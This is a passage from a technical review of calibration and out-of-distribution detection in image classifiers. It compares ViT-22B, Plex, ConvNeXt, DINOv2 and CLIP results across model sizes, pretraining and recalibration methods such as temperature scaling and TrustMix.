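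The gain is modest for such an increase in size. In the Plex study, AUROC on this test rose by 0.058 from Small to Large, or about 0.015 per doubling of the parameter count. From Large to ViT-22B it rose by about 0.008 per doubling, even though ViT-22B also had smaller patches.

Changing the score improved detection as much as changing the model did. With the largest logit as its score, plain ViT-L/32 reached an AUROC of 0.88 in the Plex study, and the version pretrained on ImageNet-21k reached 0.887. Djolonga and colleagues tested ViT-22B only with maximum softmax probability, so its AUROC with the largest logit could be higher still. A user who wants better detection on this test from a Large model should change the score before moving to a bigger network.

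### Human disagreement about labels

ViT-22B did worse than ViT-L/32 on ImageNet ReaL-H, where the target for each image is the distribution of labels that human raters chose. If $q_k(x)$ is the share of raters who chose class $k$, the loss for an image is

$$-\sum_{k} q_k(x)\,\log p_k(x)$$

The average loss was 1.09 for ViT-L/32, 1.03 for Plex-L/32 and 1.21 for ViT-22B.

Suppose that 60% of raters call the object in an image a laptop and 40% call it a notebook computer. A model that gives these classes probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 has a loss of 1.58. A model that gives them 0.7 and 0.3 has a loss of 0.70, close to the minimum of 0.67. Both models predict the majority class, so they have the same accuracy on this image.

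ViT-22B is much more accurate than ViT-L/32, which should have lowered its loss on images with a clear answer. Its average loss is higher, most likely because it gives too little probability to the classes that a minority of raters chose. It might have learned ImageNet's labelling habits so well that it can predict the official label even where people disagree. Its confidence could then match its accuracy on the official labels and still be a poor guide to how ambiguous an image is. Djolonga and colleagues note the exception but don't investigate it.

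The test covers disagreement only partly, because Tran and colleagues did not send an image to the raters if a group of models had all agreed with its original label. They treated that label as unanimous.

### Adding the Plex components

At the Large size, the Plex additions reduced ECE on ImageNet-C from 0.05 to 0.02. When Djolonga and colleagues added them to ViT-22B, ECE increased. They built two versions of this model, called Plex-22B. Both used BatchEnsemble inside the network, but one had a BatchEnsemble output layer and the other had a heteroscedastic one.

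| | ViT-22B | Plex-22B, BatchEnsemble output | Plex-22B, heteroscedastic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C accuracy | 83.7% | 81.0% | 80.9% |
| ImageNet-C NLL | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet-C ECE | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| AUROC, Places365 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| NLL on human labels | 1.21 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The paper does not state whether Plex-22B is overconfident or underconfident. If all the error is in one direction, the version with the BatchEnsemble output has an average confidence of either about 0.99 or about 0.63. Its good result on human labels makes underconfidence more likely, because an overconfident model would leave little probability for labels chosen by a minority of people. This evidence is indirect because the human labels are for clean images. If the model is underconfident, a temperature below 1 would remove much of the ECE, but Djolonga and colleagues report no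 temperature-scaled values for these models.

Djolonga and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the failure, none of which they tested. One is that they added the components only at fine-tuning, because pretraining ViT-22B again would have cost too much. Tran and colleagues had used BatchEnsemble in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Adding BatchEnsemble after pretraining multiplies weights that are already adjusted to each other by new vectors that start at random values. The usual fine-tuning recipe avoids a disruptive start by setting the output layer's weights to zero, but Djolonga and colleagues had no equivalent for the Plex components.

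Late addition probably isn't the whole explanation. Tran and colleagues got good results from the heteroscedastic layer even when they added it only at fine-tuning. When they added BatchEnsemble at that stage to a plain Large model, its AUROC on Places365 fell only from 0.828 to 0.822. But they changed just the last two layers. Because of ViT-22B's software, Djolonga and colleagues had to put BatchEnsemble in nearly every part of the network, so the random vectors affected all 48 layers. The paper mentions this difference only in a footnote, but it might have made the late addition far more harmful.

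Another possibility is that the search for good settings was too narrow. Djolonga and colleagues tried fine-tuning for 20,000 or 40,000 steps, with learning rates of 0.01 and 0.03. Plex-22B did best with 40,000 steps and a rate of 0.03, the highest values they tried, so better settings could easily lie beyond that range.

Their remaining suggestion is numerical instability. Ordinary ViTs had already become unstable at around 8 billion parameters. The values that determine the attention weights grew beyond 50,000, so each vector took nearly all its information from a single other vector, and the training loss rose. Normalising the vectors that produce these values solved the problem, and the Plex components may need a similar fix. Fine-tuning did not collapse outright, since the model reached 81% accuracy on corrupted images, but milder instability remains possible.

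The result is therefore poor evidence about whether ensembles and heteroscedastic layers help very large models. It shows that 22 billion parameters do not guarantee good calibration, because a change to the fine-tuning method raised ECE by 0.17, four times the difference between ViT-L/32 and ViT-22B.

### Calibration at five sizes on face photographs

The paper also compares ECE across sizes in its fairness tests, which include ViT-g, ViT-G and ViT-e, three models missing from the clean-image plot. Djolonga and colleagues froze the L, g, G, e and 22B models and trained a simple classifier on the features of each to predict whether people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, had the label "smiling" or "attractive". They chose these labels because both are known to show gender bias.

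Djolonga and colleagues report that ViT-22B had the highest accuracy and the lowest ECE when men and women were evaluated separately. The differences in ECE must be small, because the plots' vertical axes end at about 0.015. ECE became much larger, above 0.2 for "attractive", when they adjusted the predictions to give men and women similar rates of positive answers.

Unlike the ImageNet tests, this comparison includes both ViT-e and ViT-22B, which have the same patch size and pretraining data. But it uses two-class tasks on frozen features and includes no corrupted images. It supports a small benefit from size on ordinary photographs and can't explain the result on ImageNet-C.

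### Access to the model and later large vision transformers

Other researchers could fill many of these gaps if they had the model. Neither the paper nor Djolonga and colleagues' blog post announcing ViT-22B mentions a release of the weights, and JFT is an in-house dataset. Tran and colleagues released only the Plex models pretrained on public data, which excludes the ViT-L/32 in this comparison.

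Larger open models have appeared since. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a family of vision transformers from Meta that learn from images without labels, the largest with 6.7 billion parameters. It compares the smaller models with other models of similar size by accuracy on ImageNet-R, on ImageNet images with corrected labels, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions. Accuracy on shifted images like these is available for several vision transformers above a billion parameters, but results by size for ECE, NLL and the detection of unknown classes are much harder to find.

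Two things would complicate measuring calibration and out-of-distribution detection for DINOv3. The pretrained models don't output class probabilities, so their confidence would depend partly on the output layer researchers add. The smaller models also learned from the largest one, and the 840-million-parameter version performs almost as well as it does. If all the sizes were equally well calibrated, the shared training could be the reason.

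Two later studies come close to the necessary experiment. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) plots confidence against observed frequency on chest X-rays, but compares models by pretraining instead of size. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) covers DINOv3 models from 22 million to 7 billion parameters and includes CIFAR-10 with 15 kinds of corruption. Measuring the ECE and NLL of classifiers trained on those models' features would show how both change over a 300-fold range of sizes, with 16-pixel patches throughout.

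## Newer classifiers that are underconfident on clean images

Most models in the 2021 comparison were slightly overconfident on clean images. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three recent models were instead underconfident on ImageNet. Their underconfidence raised calibration error on clean images but lowered it on corrupted ones. Temperature scaling corrected calibration on clean images but sometimes worsened it on heavily corrupted ones.

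### Two generations of models

Hekler and colleagues compared three established models with three newer ones, using public weights for all six.

| Model | Generation | Design | Pretraining before ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | older | convolutional | none |
| Swin-S3-B | older | attention within windows | none |
| ViT-B/16 | older | attention | ImageNet-21k |
| BEiT-B/16 | newer | attention | ImageNet-22k, masked images, then labels |
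| EVA-S/14 | newer | attention | ImageNet-22k, masked images |
| ConvNeXt-B | newer | convolutional | ImageNet-22k |

Training for BEiT and EVA starts with masked image modelling, which hides some patches of each image and teaches the network to predict what is missing. Hekler and colleagues call the newer models foundation models in the abstract on their paper's online listing.

The newer models are not larger. ConvNeXt, BEiT, Swin and the ViT are all Base models, and EVA is a Small one. EVA's description matches Hugging Face's *eva02_small_patch14_336.mim_in22k_ft_in1k*, weights for 336-pixel images. MMPretrain, an image-model library, lists EVA-02 Small at about 22 million parameters, a quarter of ViT-B/16's 86 million.

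The study includes only one size of each model family, so it compares generations and can't show how confidence changes as a given model grows. The generations also differ in several ways. All three newer models had extra pretraining data, but only one of the three older models did. The two most similar models are ViT-B/16 and BEiT-B/16, which have nearly the same architecture and similar pretraining images but different training methods.

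### Clean images

Hekler and colleagues fitted the temperatures on a random 10% of the ImageNet validation set and tested on the other 45,000 images. They used 15 equal-count bins.

| Clean ImageNet | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 81.8% | 0.038 | 0.021 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 86.2% | 0.094 | 0.016 |

If all of ConvNeXt's calibration error is underconfidence, its average confidence is only about 77%. Binning can't explain an error this large, because with 3,000 images per bin, a perfectly calibrated model of the same accuracy would have an expected ECE of at most about 0.005. The methods section describes equal-width bins rather than equal-count ones, but the result on clean images also held with 25 and 50 bins and with a root-mean-square version of ECE.

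Hekler and colleagues say that this contradicts the 2021 study by Minderer and colleagues, which found accuracy and calibration improving together in newer models. The contradiction is limited because it depends on comparing models before temperature scaling, and the 2021 study relied mainly on scaled values. After scaling, ConvNeXt is both more accurate and slightly better calibrated than the ViT.

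Temperature scaling barely improved Swin's calibration. Swin's confidence may be too high on some predictions and too low on others, which a single temperature can't fix. Two more flexible methods, isotonic regression and splines, fit a curve that maps the model's original probabilities to corrected ones. Both gave lower ECE than temperature scaling on clean images for all six models.

### Corrupted images and new photographs

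The corrupted test used 95 versions of ImageNet-C, made from 19 corruption types at five severities. As severity increased, ECE rose for the older models and fell for the newer ones, although every model became less accurate.

The models split the same way on ImageNet-V2. Compared with clean ImageNet, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. On ImageNet-A, the older models' ECE rose sharply, while the newer models' ECE stayed about the same, with ConvNeXt's falling slightly. The ImageNet-A comparison is unfair to ResNet-50, since the dataset contains only images that a ResNet-50 got wrong.

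Distribution shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in all six models. The older models were already overconfident and became more so. The newer ones were underconfident on clean images, so shift at first brought their confidence closer to their accuracy.

### When temperature scaling raises calibration error

A little algebra shows when recalibrating on clean images does harm. Let $u$ be the amount by which a model's average confidence falls short of its accuracy on clean images. Let $s$ be the amount by which a shift raises confidence relative to accuracy. If the errors in a test set all have the same direction, then on shifted images

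$$\text{ECE before scaling} = |s-u|, \qquad \text{ECE after scaling} \approx s$$

The second expression assumes that scaling adds about as much confidence to shifted images as it does to clean ones. Scaling then increases ECE whenever

$$s > \frac{u}{2}$$

For ConvNeXt, $u$ is about 0.094, so temperature scaling should start to worsen calibration once $s$ passes 0.047. The shift in ImageNet-V2 is probably too mild to reach that threshold. If the newer models were still underconfident there, the fall in their ECE implies that $s$ is between 0.022 and 0.037. Temperature scaling did lower ConvNeXt's ECE on ImageNet-V2, but raised it on the much harder ImageNet-A.

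Recalibration began to harm EVA under smaller shifts than it did ConvNeXt. Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 of ImageNet-C and by 0.034 at severity 5. The other three recalibration methods that Hekler and colleagues tried also worsened EVA's calibration at those severities, and recalibration raised its ECE even on ImageNet-V2. EVA may have been less underconfident than ConvNeXt initially, so a smaller shift was enough to pass the halfway point.

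For an overconfident model, $u$ is negative and temperature scaling lowers confidence. This is the right adjustment for both clean and shifted images, so recalibration helped ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-V2 and, to a lesser extent, on ImageNet-A.

The rule is only approximate, because the same test set can contain errors in both directions. This seems to have happened with ConvNeXt on ImageNet-A, where its ECE was about as high as on clean images and scaling raised it. If all the errors had the same direction, these results would mean that the model had become overconfident, but Hekler and colleagues describe ConvNeXt as still underconfident under severe shift.

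### The same pattern in older architectures

A second study, *TrustMix*, allows a better check of the rule. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026) tested a ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-152, both trained on ImageNet, using public weights from the software library torchvision. They used half of the ImageNet validation set for recalibration and applied one randomly chosen corruption at severity 5 to each image in the other half.

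Without recalibration, the ViT's ECE was 0.058 on clean images and 0.028 on corrupted ones. If the model was underconfident on clean images and overconfident on corrupted ones, $s$ is the sum of the two, 0.086, and the ECE on corrupted images after temperature scaling should be close to that. The measured value was 0.101. For ResNet-152, the ECE was 0.132 on clean images and 0.040 on corrupted ones, which gives a prediction of 0.172, and the measured value was 0.183. Ziomek and colleagues don't report the direction of the errors, but it would be hard to get such close agreement if the models had been overconfident on clean images.

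Both architectures belong to the older group in Hekler and colleagues' comparison, but here they behave like the newer group. The ViT-B/16 in that comparison had an ECE of 0.038 on clean images and a higher ECE under shift. Pinto and colleagues measured 0.014 on clean images for another ViT-B/16. The three ViT-B/16s have the same number of parameters, but their clean ECEs differ by a factor of four. Underconfidence on clean images therefore probably comes from how a model was trained, for example with label smoothing, rather than from its architecture or size.

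Hekler and colleagues do not identify the cause. They list architecture, pretraining data, data augmentation and regularization as candidates, and say that separating their effects would require many new training runs.

### Robustness or cancellation

The newer models may have low calibration error under shift because they are better at lowering their confidence when images get harder, or because the shift cancels out their underconfidence on clean images.

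Cancellation explains the downward trend well. Once temperature scaling had removed EVA's initial calibration error, its ECE rose at high severities. A model whose confidence tracked its accuracy at every severity would have a low ECE on clean images too, and scaling would leave it almost unchanged.

Cancellation doesn't fully explain the newer models' lower ECE under severe shift, because they still had lower ECE than the older models after recalibration. The newer models' confidence also rose less relative to their accuracy, so they had a smaller $s$, which doesn't depend on their calibration on clean images.

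Some of this advantage probably comes from higher accuracy. In the 2021 comparison, a ViT's ECE on ImageNet-C was roughly proportional to its error rate, and a model that makes fewer mistakes has less room to be overconfident. Hekler and colleagues don't compare the two generations at equal error rates. That comparison is possible for ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, because *Data for "Beyond Overconfidence"* (2025) contains all six models' logits on both. The ImageNet-C outputs are available on request.

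Relying on the errors to cancel is risky because the unscaled model is well calibrated only at the severity where $s$ equals $u$. It is underconfident on cleaner images and overconfident on more degraded ones. A user would need to know in advance how degraded the images will be, and could then fit a temperature on similar images instead.

### Adjusting confidence image by image

No single temperature can calibrate a model that is underconfident on clean images and overconfident on badly corrupted ones. One early remedy was to fit the temperature on validation images with added noise. This improved calibration under shift, but Kim and Kwon (2024) point out in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset* that it made calibration on clean images worse than no recalibration.

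Kim and Kwon instead give each image its own temperature, based on a quantity called the free energy:

$$F(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(z_k)$$

Free energy is low when at least one logit is large. The softmax discards this information, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The method estimates the distribution of free energy separately for correct and wrong predictions, then adjusts the temperature according to which group an image resembles.

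TrustMix, the method that Ziomek and colleagues propose, uses the Mahalanobis distance between an image's features and the average features of the training images. It computes this distance after each of the ViT's 12 layers and after the final normalization, and takes the mean. A small network converts the distance into a trust weight $w(x)$ between 0 and 1, which can only fall as the distance grows. The adjusted logits are

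$$\mu(x) = w(x)\,\bigl(\alpha z(x) + \beta\bigr) + \bigl(1-w(x)\bigr)\,\mu_0$$

where $\mu_0$ contains the model's average logits on the training images, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ rescale and move the original ones. A further step shrinks each logit according to an estimate of its variance. For an image very unlike the training data, the output approaches a fixed set of probabilities that no longer depends on the image.

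The method can learn all this from clean images because some of them are also unusual. When Ziomek and colleagues removed the most unusual ones from the calibration set, performance under shift usually dropped much more than when they removed the same number at random.

The table compares TrustMix with three other methods. Density-aware calibration raises the temperature for images whose features are rare in the training data. The order-preserving network transforms the logits flexibly while keeping their order.

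| ECE | ViT-B/16, clean | ViT-B/16, severity 5 | ResNet-152, clean | ResNet-152, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.058 | 0.028 | 0.132 | 0.040 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.034 | 0.101 | 0.035 | 0.183 |
| Density-aware calibration | 0.037 | 0.074 | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| Order-preserving network | 0.014 | 0.039 | 0.010 | 0.088 |
| TrustMix | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.069 |

For the ViT, TrustMix corrected most of the calibration error on clean images without worsening calibration under corruption. Its ECE at severity 5 was statistically tied with the unadjusted model's, so it preserved calibration that was already good. For ResNet-152, it was worse than no recalibration, despite the claim in the paper's text that TrustMix was best or tied for best under shift in every setting.

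The order-preserving network also did fairly well, even though it doesn't measure how unusual an image is. Some of TrustMix's advantage over temperature scaling may therefore come from its greater flexibility rather than from its use of distance.

NLL changed less dramatically. On corrupted images it was 3.25 for the unadjusted ViT, 3.27 after temperature scaling and 3.28 with TrustMix. The increase in ECE from 0.028 to 0.101 barely affects NLL, because most of the NLL comes from the model's many mistakes at severity 5. For ResNet-152, temperature scaling raised NLL from 3.49 to 3.61 and TrustMix raised it to 3.67.

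### Models that start out calibrated or overconfident

Temperature scaling is less risky for models that are overconfident on clean images, but it often corrects only part of the error under shift. Ziomek and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-100, and temperature scaling reduced its ECE at severity 5 from 0.288 to 0.225. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) also reports that standard methods often help on corrupted CIFAR-100 images but help much less when the corruption is severe, especially when it is noise.

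Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, studied a shift that leaves image quality unchanged. They trained models to recognise 25 broad categories, such as dogs, using only some kinds from each category, then tested them on kinds missing from training. The correct answer for an unfamiliar breed is still "dog", so ECE still applies.

| Model | Test images | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
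|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | familiar kinds | 84.1% | 92.5% | 0.084 |
| ViT-B/16 | new kinds | 50.1% | 83.9% | 0.338 |
| ConvNeXt-T | familiar kinds | 91.3% | 95.4% | 0.041 |
| ConvNeXt-T | new kinds | 61.3% | 86.7% | 0.254 |

Su and colleagues trained these models from scratch, and both were overconfident even on familiar kinds. ConvNeXt-T is a smaller version of the design that Hekler and colleagues found to be underconfident, so its overconfidence is more evidence that the design itself does not cause underconfidence. Recalibrating on familiar kinds narrowed the gap in ECE between familiar and new kinds but did not close it. For the ViT, removing all of the 0.084 would still leave an error of about 0.25.

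The shift to new kinds also lowered confidence less than image damage did. Su and colleagues corrupted familiar images until a ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it did on new kinds. Its confidence fell by 17.3 percentage points on the corrupted images but by only 9.9 on the new kinds, averaged over four datasets. Good calibration on ImageNet-C therefore does not guarantee good calibration on clear photographs of unfamiliar things.

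Models that are almost perfectly calibrated on clean satellite images can become badly calibrated under simulated cloud. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained simple output layers on 16 frozen networks, including ViT-B and ViT-L. On two datasets of colour images, average ECE on clean images was 0.023 for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 0.024 for general-purpose ones. At the third severity of simulated cloud, it rose to 0.44 for the satellite and aerial networks and 0.25 for the general-purpose ones. Temperature scaling could not counteract this, as expected when the clean images give it almost nothing to correct.

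Lehmann and colleagues also tried an output layer based on a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. This layer roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

### Medical images

Hekler and colleagues also tested whether their ImageNet findings apply to medicine. They adapted ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and BEiT models, all pretrained on ImageNet, to four diagnostic tasks. For each task, they first trained a new output layer with the rest of the network frozen, then trained the whole network with lower learning rates in the early layers.

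| Task | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer on ultrasound | 780 | 2 |
| Pneumonia on children's chest X-rays | 5,586 | 2 |
| Pigmented skin lesions | 10,015 | 7 |
| Retinal disease on optical scans | 109,309 | 4 |

The two convolutional models, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four tasks. Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolutions suit medical images because they pick up local textures and edges at several scales, but did not test this explanation.

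The breast ultrasound result is weak evidence about calibration. Even if all 780 images had been used for testing, 15 bins would hold only 52 images each. At 85% accuracy, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.04 between confidence and accuracy in a perfectly calibrated bin. This bias is smaller for more accurate models, so it also favours the convolutional ones. The agreement across four tasks is more convincing than any single result, although each architecture has only one model.

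Temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable recalibration methods on medical images, whereas isotonic regression and splines had been best on clean ImageNet. Isotonic regression and splines fit more flexible curves, which need more data, and some of the medical calibration sets were small.

Hekler and colleagues added 15 kinds of corruption to the skin images, including some that occur in clinics, such as black corners and writing on the image. ECE rose along with the error rate for every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, whose ECE had fallen on ImageNet. That fall disappeared after retraining on a medical dataset, and they conclude that it came from training rather than architecture. BEiT's ECE increased the least, but ConvNeXt had the lowest ECE and the highest accuracy on the corrupted images.

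Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt with temperature scaling where reliable confidence matters. The skin results support choosing ConvNeXt, but whether temperature scaling helps depends on the images. It cut ConvNeXt's ECE to a sixth of its original value on clean ImageNet and raised it on ImageNet-A.

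## Model size against pretraining in a 2025 study of calibration under shift

Hekler and colleagues could not isolate the effect of extra pretraining on calibration, because their newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, fine-tuned several pretrained networks, trained others from scratch on the same tasks, and found that the pretrained ones were much better calibrated under shift. Among the networks trained from scratch, calibration tended to worsen as size increased, so they credited the improvement to pretraining rather than size. Their evidence for pretraining is good, but they did not compare pretrained models of different sizes. Studies that did have found both better and worse calibration in larger models.

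### The tasks and the models

Roschewitz and colleagues avoided synthetic corruption and used shifts that occur in practice.

| Dataset | Images | What changes | Classes | Training images | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | animals | kinds within each class | 17 | 37,570 | 1,700 |
| Entity30 | animals and objects | kinds within each class | 30 | not given | not given |
| CameLyon | tissue slides | staining | 2 | 272,192 | 119,958 |
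| CXR | chest X-rays | scanner, patients, disease rate | 2 | 129,732 | 25,000 |
| RETINA | eye scans | scanner, patients, disease rate | 5 | 35,126 | 5,406 |
| EMBED | mammograms | scanner | 4 | 169,758 | 152,996 |
| iCam | wildlife cameras | location, species frequency | 182 | 129,809 | 57,752 |
| DomainNet | photographs | drawings and paintings instead | 345 | 217,630 | 124,702 |

They trained six models from scratch on each dataset: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B. They also fine-tuned four pretrained networks: CLIP, DINOv2-Base (a vision transformer Meta trained on 142 million unlabeled images), MAE-Base (trained to fill in hidden image patches) and SigLIP (trained to match images with text). On the four medical datasets, they added BioMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for biomedical images.

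They trained every network with five losses: the standard one, label smoothing, a penalty on very certain predictions, label smoothing combined with that penalty, and focal loss, which gives less weight to images the model already classifies confidently. This produced 420 models, one for each combination of network, dataset and loss, so they seem not to have repeated runs from different random starting points. Chance could therefore explain some of the smaller differences.

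After training, the study applied ten recalibration methods, including temperature scaling, isotonic regression and Kim and Kwon's energy-based method. The most useful change was adding photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the recalibration images. Each texture's target label gave every class the same probability. Low confidence is correct on such images, so the fitted temperature rises and the model becomes less confident on all other images too. This improved calibration under shift for single models with every recalibration method, but often worsened it on unshifted images. When the other methods also used the texture images, the energy-based method had no significant advantage.

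### What the size comparison varies

In the main comparison, the pretrained networks were better calibrated under shift than the networks trained from scratch, even though the latter had the benefit of energy-based recalibration. The pretrained networks were also larger than most of the others, so Roschewitz and colleagues added a size comparison in an appendix. It plots ECE on unshifted and shifted images for the networks trained from scratch, in order of size, next to a ViT-B fine-tuned from DINOv2.

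Calibration tended to worsen with size among the networks trained from scratch. The appendix gives no ECE values or parameter counts, but the standard versions have about 4 to 5 million parameters for MobileNet and the smallest EfficientNet, 12 million for ResNet-18, 26 million for ResNet-50, 29 million for ConvNeXt-T and 86 million for ViT-B.

This is weak evidence about size, because almost every step up in size also changes the architecture. Only the two ResNets come from the same family. ViT-B is the largest of the six models and the only one without convolutions. Vision transformers need a lot of training data, so a ViT-B trained from scratch on 35,000 eye scans may be badly calibrated because it had too little data.

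*Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) has a cleaner test, which varies size within two families of very small networks. The smallest model in each family had the lowest ECE. In the convolutional family, ECE rose and then fell with size. The smallest model there had 41.7% accuracy and 42.5% average confidence, while a mid-sized one had 71.8% accuracy and 83% average confidence. Because ECE uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, the smallest model's confidence must have been fairly close to its accuracy within most bins. The paper attributes that model's low ECE to the near match between its overall accuracy and average confidence, but that match alone can't produce a low ECE.

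The two ViT-Bs have almost the same architecture and number of parameters, so comparing them is a much better test of pretraining. The one fine-tuned from DINOv2 was clearly better calibrated, and model size can't explain the difference.

Model size may still have contributed indirectly. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *Is an Ultra Large Natural Image-Based Foundation Model Superior to a Retina-Specific Model...?* that the smaller DINOv2 models learned from the outputs of a much larger vision transformer. The pretraining that helped ViT-B therefore depended on a bigger model.

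The larger gap in the evidence is that DINOv2-Base is the only pretrained model in the size comparison. Roschewitz and colleagues show that pretraining helps calibration at one size, and that among networks without pretraining, larger ones tend to be worse calibrated. Pretraining may change the effect of size, so a larger pretrained model could still be better calibrated than a smaller one.

### How much of the gain is accuracy

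Roschewitz and colleagues found that the pretrained models' advantage under shift was especially clear in the Brier score. They acknowledge that this partly reflects better accuracy. A simple case shows how large that part can be. If a two-class model has the same confidence $c$ on every image and an accuracy of $\alpha$, then

$$\mathrm{Brier} = 2\bigl[(c-\alpha)^2 + \alpha(1-\alpha)\bigr]$$

The first term comes from miscalibration, and the second depends only on accuracy. A model with 70% accuracy and a confidence of 0.8 has a score of 0.44. Perfect recalibration would reduce it to 0.42. Raising accuracy to 80% and confidence to 0.9 would reduce it to 0.34, although the model would be just as overconfident.

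The pretrained models also had lower ECE, which is better evidence of improved calibration. But accuracy may explain part of the difference too, since Minderer and colleagues found that a ViT's ECE on corrupted images was roughly proportional to its error rate. Roschewitz and colleagues did not compare pretrained models with equally accurate ones trained from scratch.

Some of the test sets are also small enough for chance to inflate the measured calibration error. With 15 bins, Living17's 1,700 shifted images would give about 113 per bin, and a perfectly calibrated bin with 80% accuracy would show an average gap of 0.03 between confidence and accuracy. One of the six shifted sets in EMBED has only 498 images, which would raise the gap to about 0.055. This bias slightly favours the pretrained models because they are more accurate. But chance is unlikely to explain their advantage, which appeared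 across all eight tasks, most of which have far larger test sets.

### Why more pretraining data did not help BiT

In the 2021 comparison, increasing BiT's pretraining set from 1.3 million to 300 million images had no consistent effect on ECE. This doesn't rule out a large calibration benefit from pretraining, because every BiT model was pretrained, whereas the 2025 study included networks trained from scratch. Even the smallest BiT pretraining set, ImageNet, has almost five times as many images as CameLyon, the largest training set in the table above. Most of the benefit of pretraining may come from the first million or so images.

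One plausible reason is that networks can grow more confident even after they classify nearly all their training images correctly, as Guo and colleagues described. A large network trained from scratch on a small dataset can reach that point by memorising images, before it has learned features that work on new ones, whereas a pretrained network already has useful features. Roschewitz and colleagues did not test this explanation.

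Architecture could also account for the difference, since BiT is convolutional and the clearest comparison from 2025 uses ViT-B. In the Plex study, Large vision transformers pretrained on JFT had lower average ECE than those pretrained on ImageNet-21k, so more data may help transformers where it does not help BiT. However, the BiT models were temperature-scaled and the Plex models were not. Fine-tuning both architectures on a small dataset after different amounts of pretraining, including none, would separate these explanations.

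The BiT values were also for clean images, where pretraining may matter less. In their satellite study, Lehmann and colleagues included a baseline with no pretraining, a simple network with random convolutional filters. Averaged over four classification datasets, its ECE on clean images was 0.039, about the same as the averages for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images (0.034) and on ordinary photographs (0.038). At the third severity of simulated cloud, its ECE was 0.65, higher than that of any pretrained network. The baseline also had a different architecture and was less accurate, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap. The use of clean images can't fully explain the BiT result, because Roschewitz and colleagues found that pretraining improved calibration on unshifted images too.

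### CLIP at two sizes

*Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2023) directly compares two of CLIP's pretrained vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. ViT-L/14 has about three and a half times as many parameters as ViT-B/16. The paper reports ECE on ImageNet and on five shifted sets: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

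Zero-shot classification uses CLIP without fine-tuning. Contrastive fine-tuning keeps CLIP's original training objective, which matches images with text. CaRot, the method Oh and colleagues propose, extends contrastive fine-tuning with a penalty that encourages more varied image features and with self-distillation, in which the model learns partly from the predictions of a slowly updated copy of itself.

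| ECE without temperature scaling | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | ViT-L/14, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, shifted | ViT-L/14, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.057 | 0.059 | 0.074 | 0.071 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.088 | 0.099 or 0.106 | 0.219 | 0.204 or 0.252 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 0.051 | 0.099 or 0.106 | 0.147 | 0.204 or 0.252 |
| Contrastive fine-tuning | 0.064 | 0.073 | 0.184 | 0.147 |
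| CaRot | 0.047 | 0.035 | 0.079 | 0.074 |

The rows for standard fine-tuning and for linear probing followed by fine-tuning have alternative values because the paper's summary and detailed tables swap their ViT-L/14 results. Under shift, the larger model is worse calibrated with linear probing followed by fine-tuning, whichever table is right. With standard fine-tuning, whether it is better or worse calibrated under shift depends on which table is right. It is better calibrated under shift with the other three methods, though the difference is sizeable only with contrastive fine-tuning.

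Even these improvements are smaller than the gains in accuracy. With zero-shot classification, contrastive fine-tuning and CaRot, the larger model made about 30% fewer mistakes on the shifted sets, but its ECE fell by only 3%, 20% and 7% respectively. If ECE were proportional to the error rate, as it roughly was for ViTs on ImageNet-C in 2021, it would have fallen by about 30%. The larger CLIP model therefore seems no better calibrated than its accuracy would predict, and possibly worse.

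The fine-tuning method affected calibration under shift more than model size did. Adding self-distillation to contrastive fine-tuning reduced ViT-B/16's ECE from 0.184 to 0.077, while using the larger ViT-L/14 instead reduced ECE only to 0.147.

Standard fine-tuning also nearly tripled the ECE of CLIP's ViT-B/16 under shift, from 0.074 to 0.219, while accuracy on the same images hardly changed (58.4% before and 57.5% after). Pretraining may therefore give a model good calibration that careless fine-tuning removes. Roschewitz and colleagues found that, even after fine-tuning, pretrained models were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, but they did not compare them with the same models before fine-tuning.

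### DINOv2 at three sizes

Hou and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 Small, Base and Large (21, 86 and 303 million parameters) on retinal images. The three models share a 14-pixel patch size, pretraining images and a fine-tuning recipe, so this is a better-controlled comparison of size than the six designs trained from scratch.

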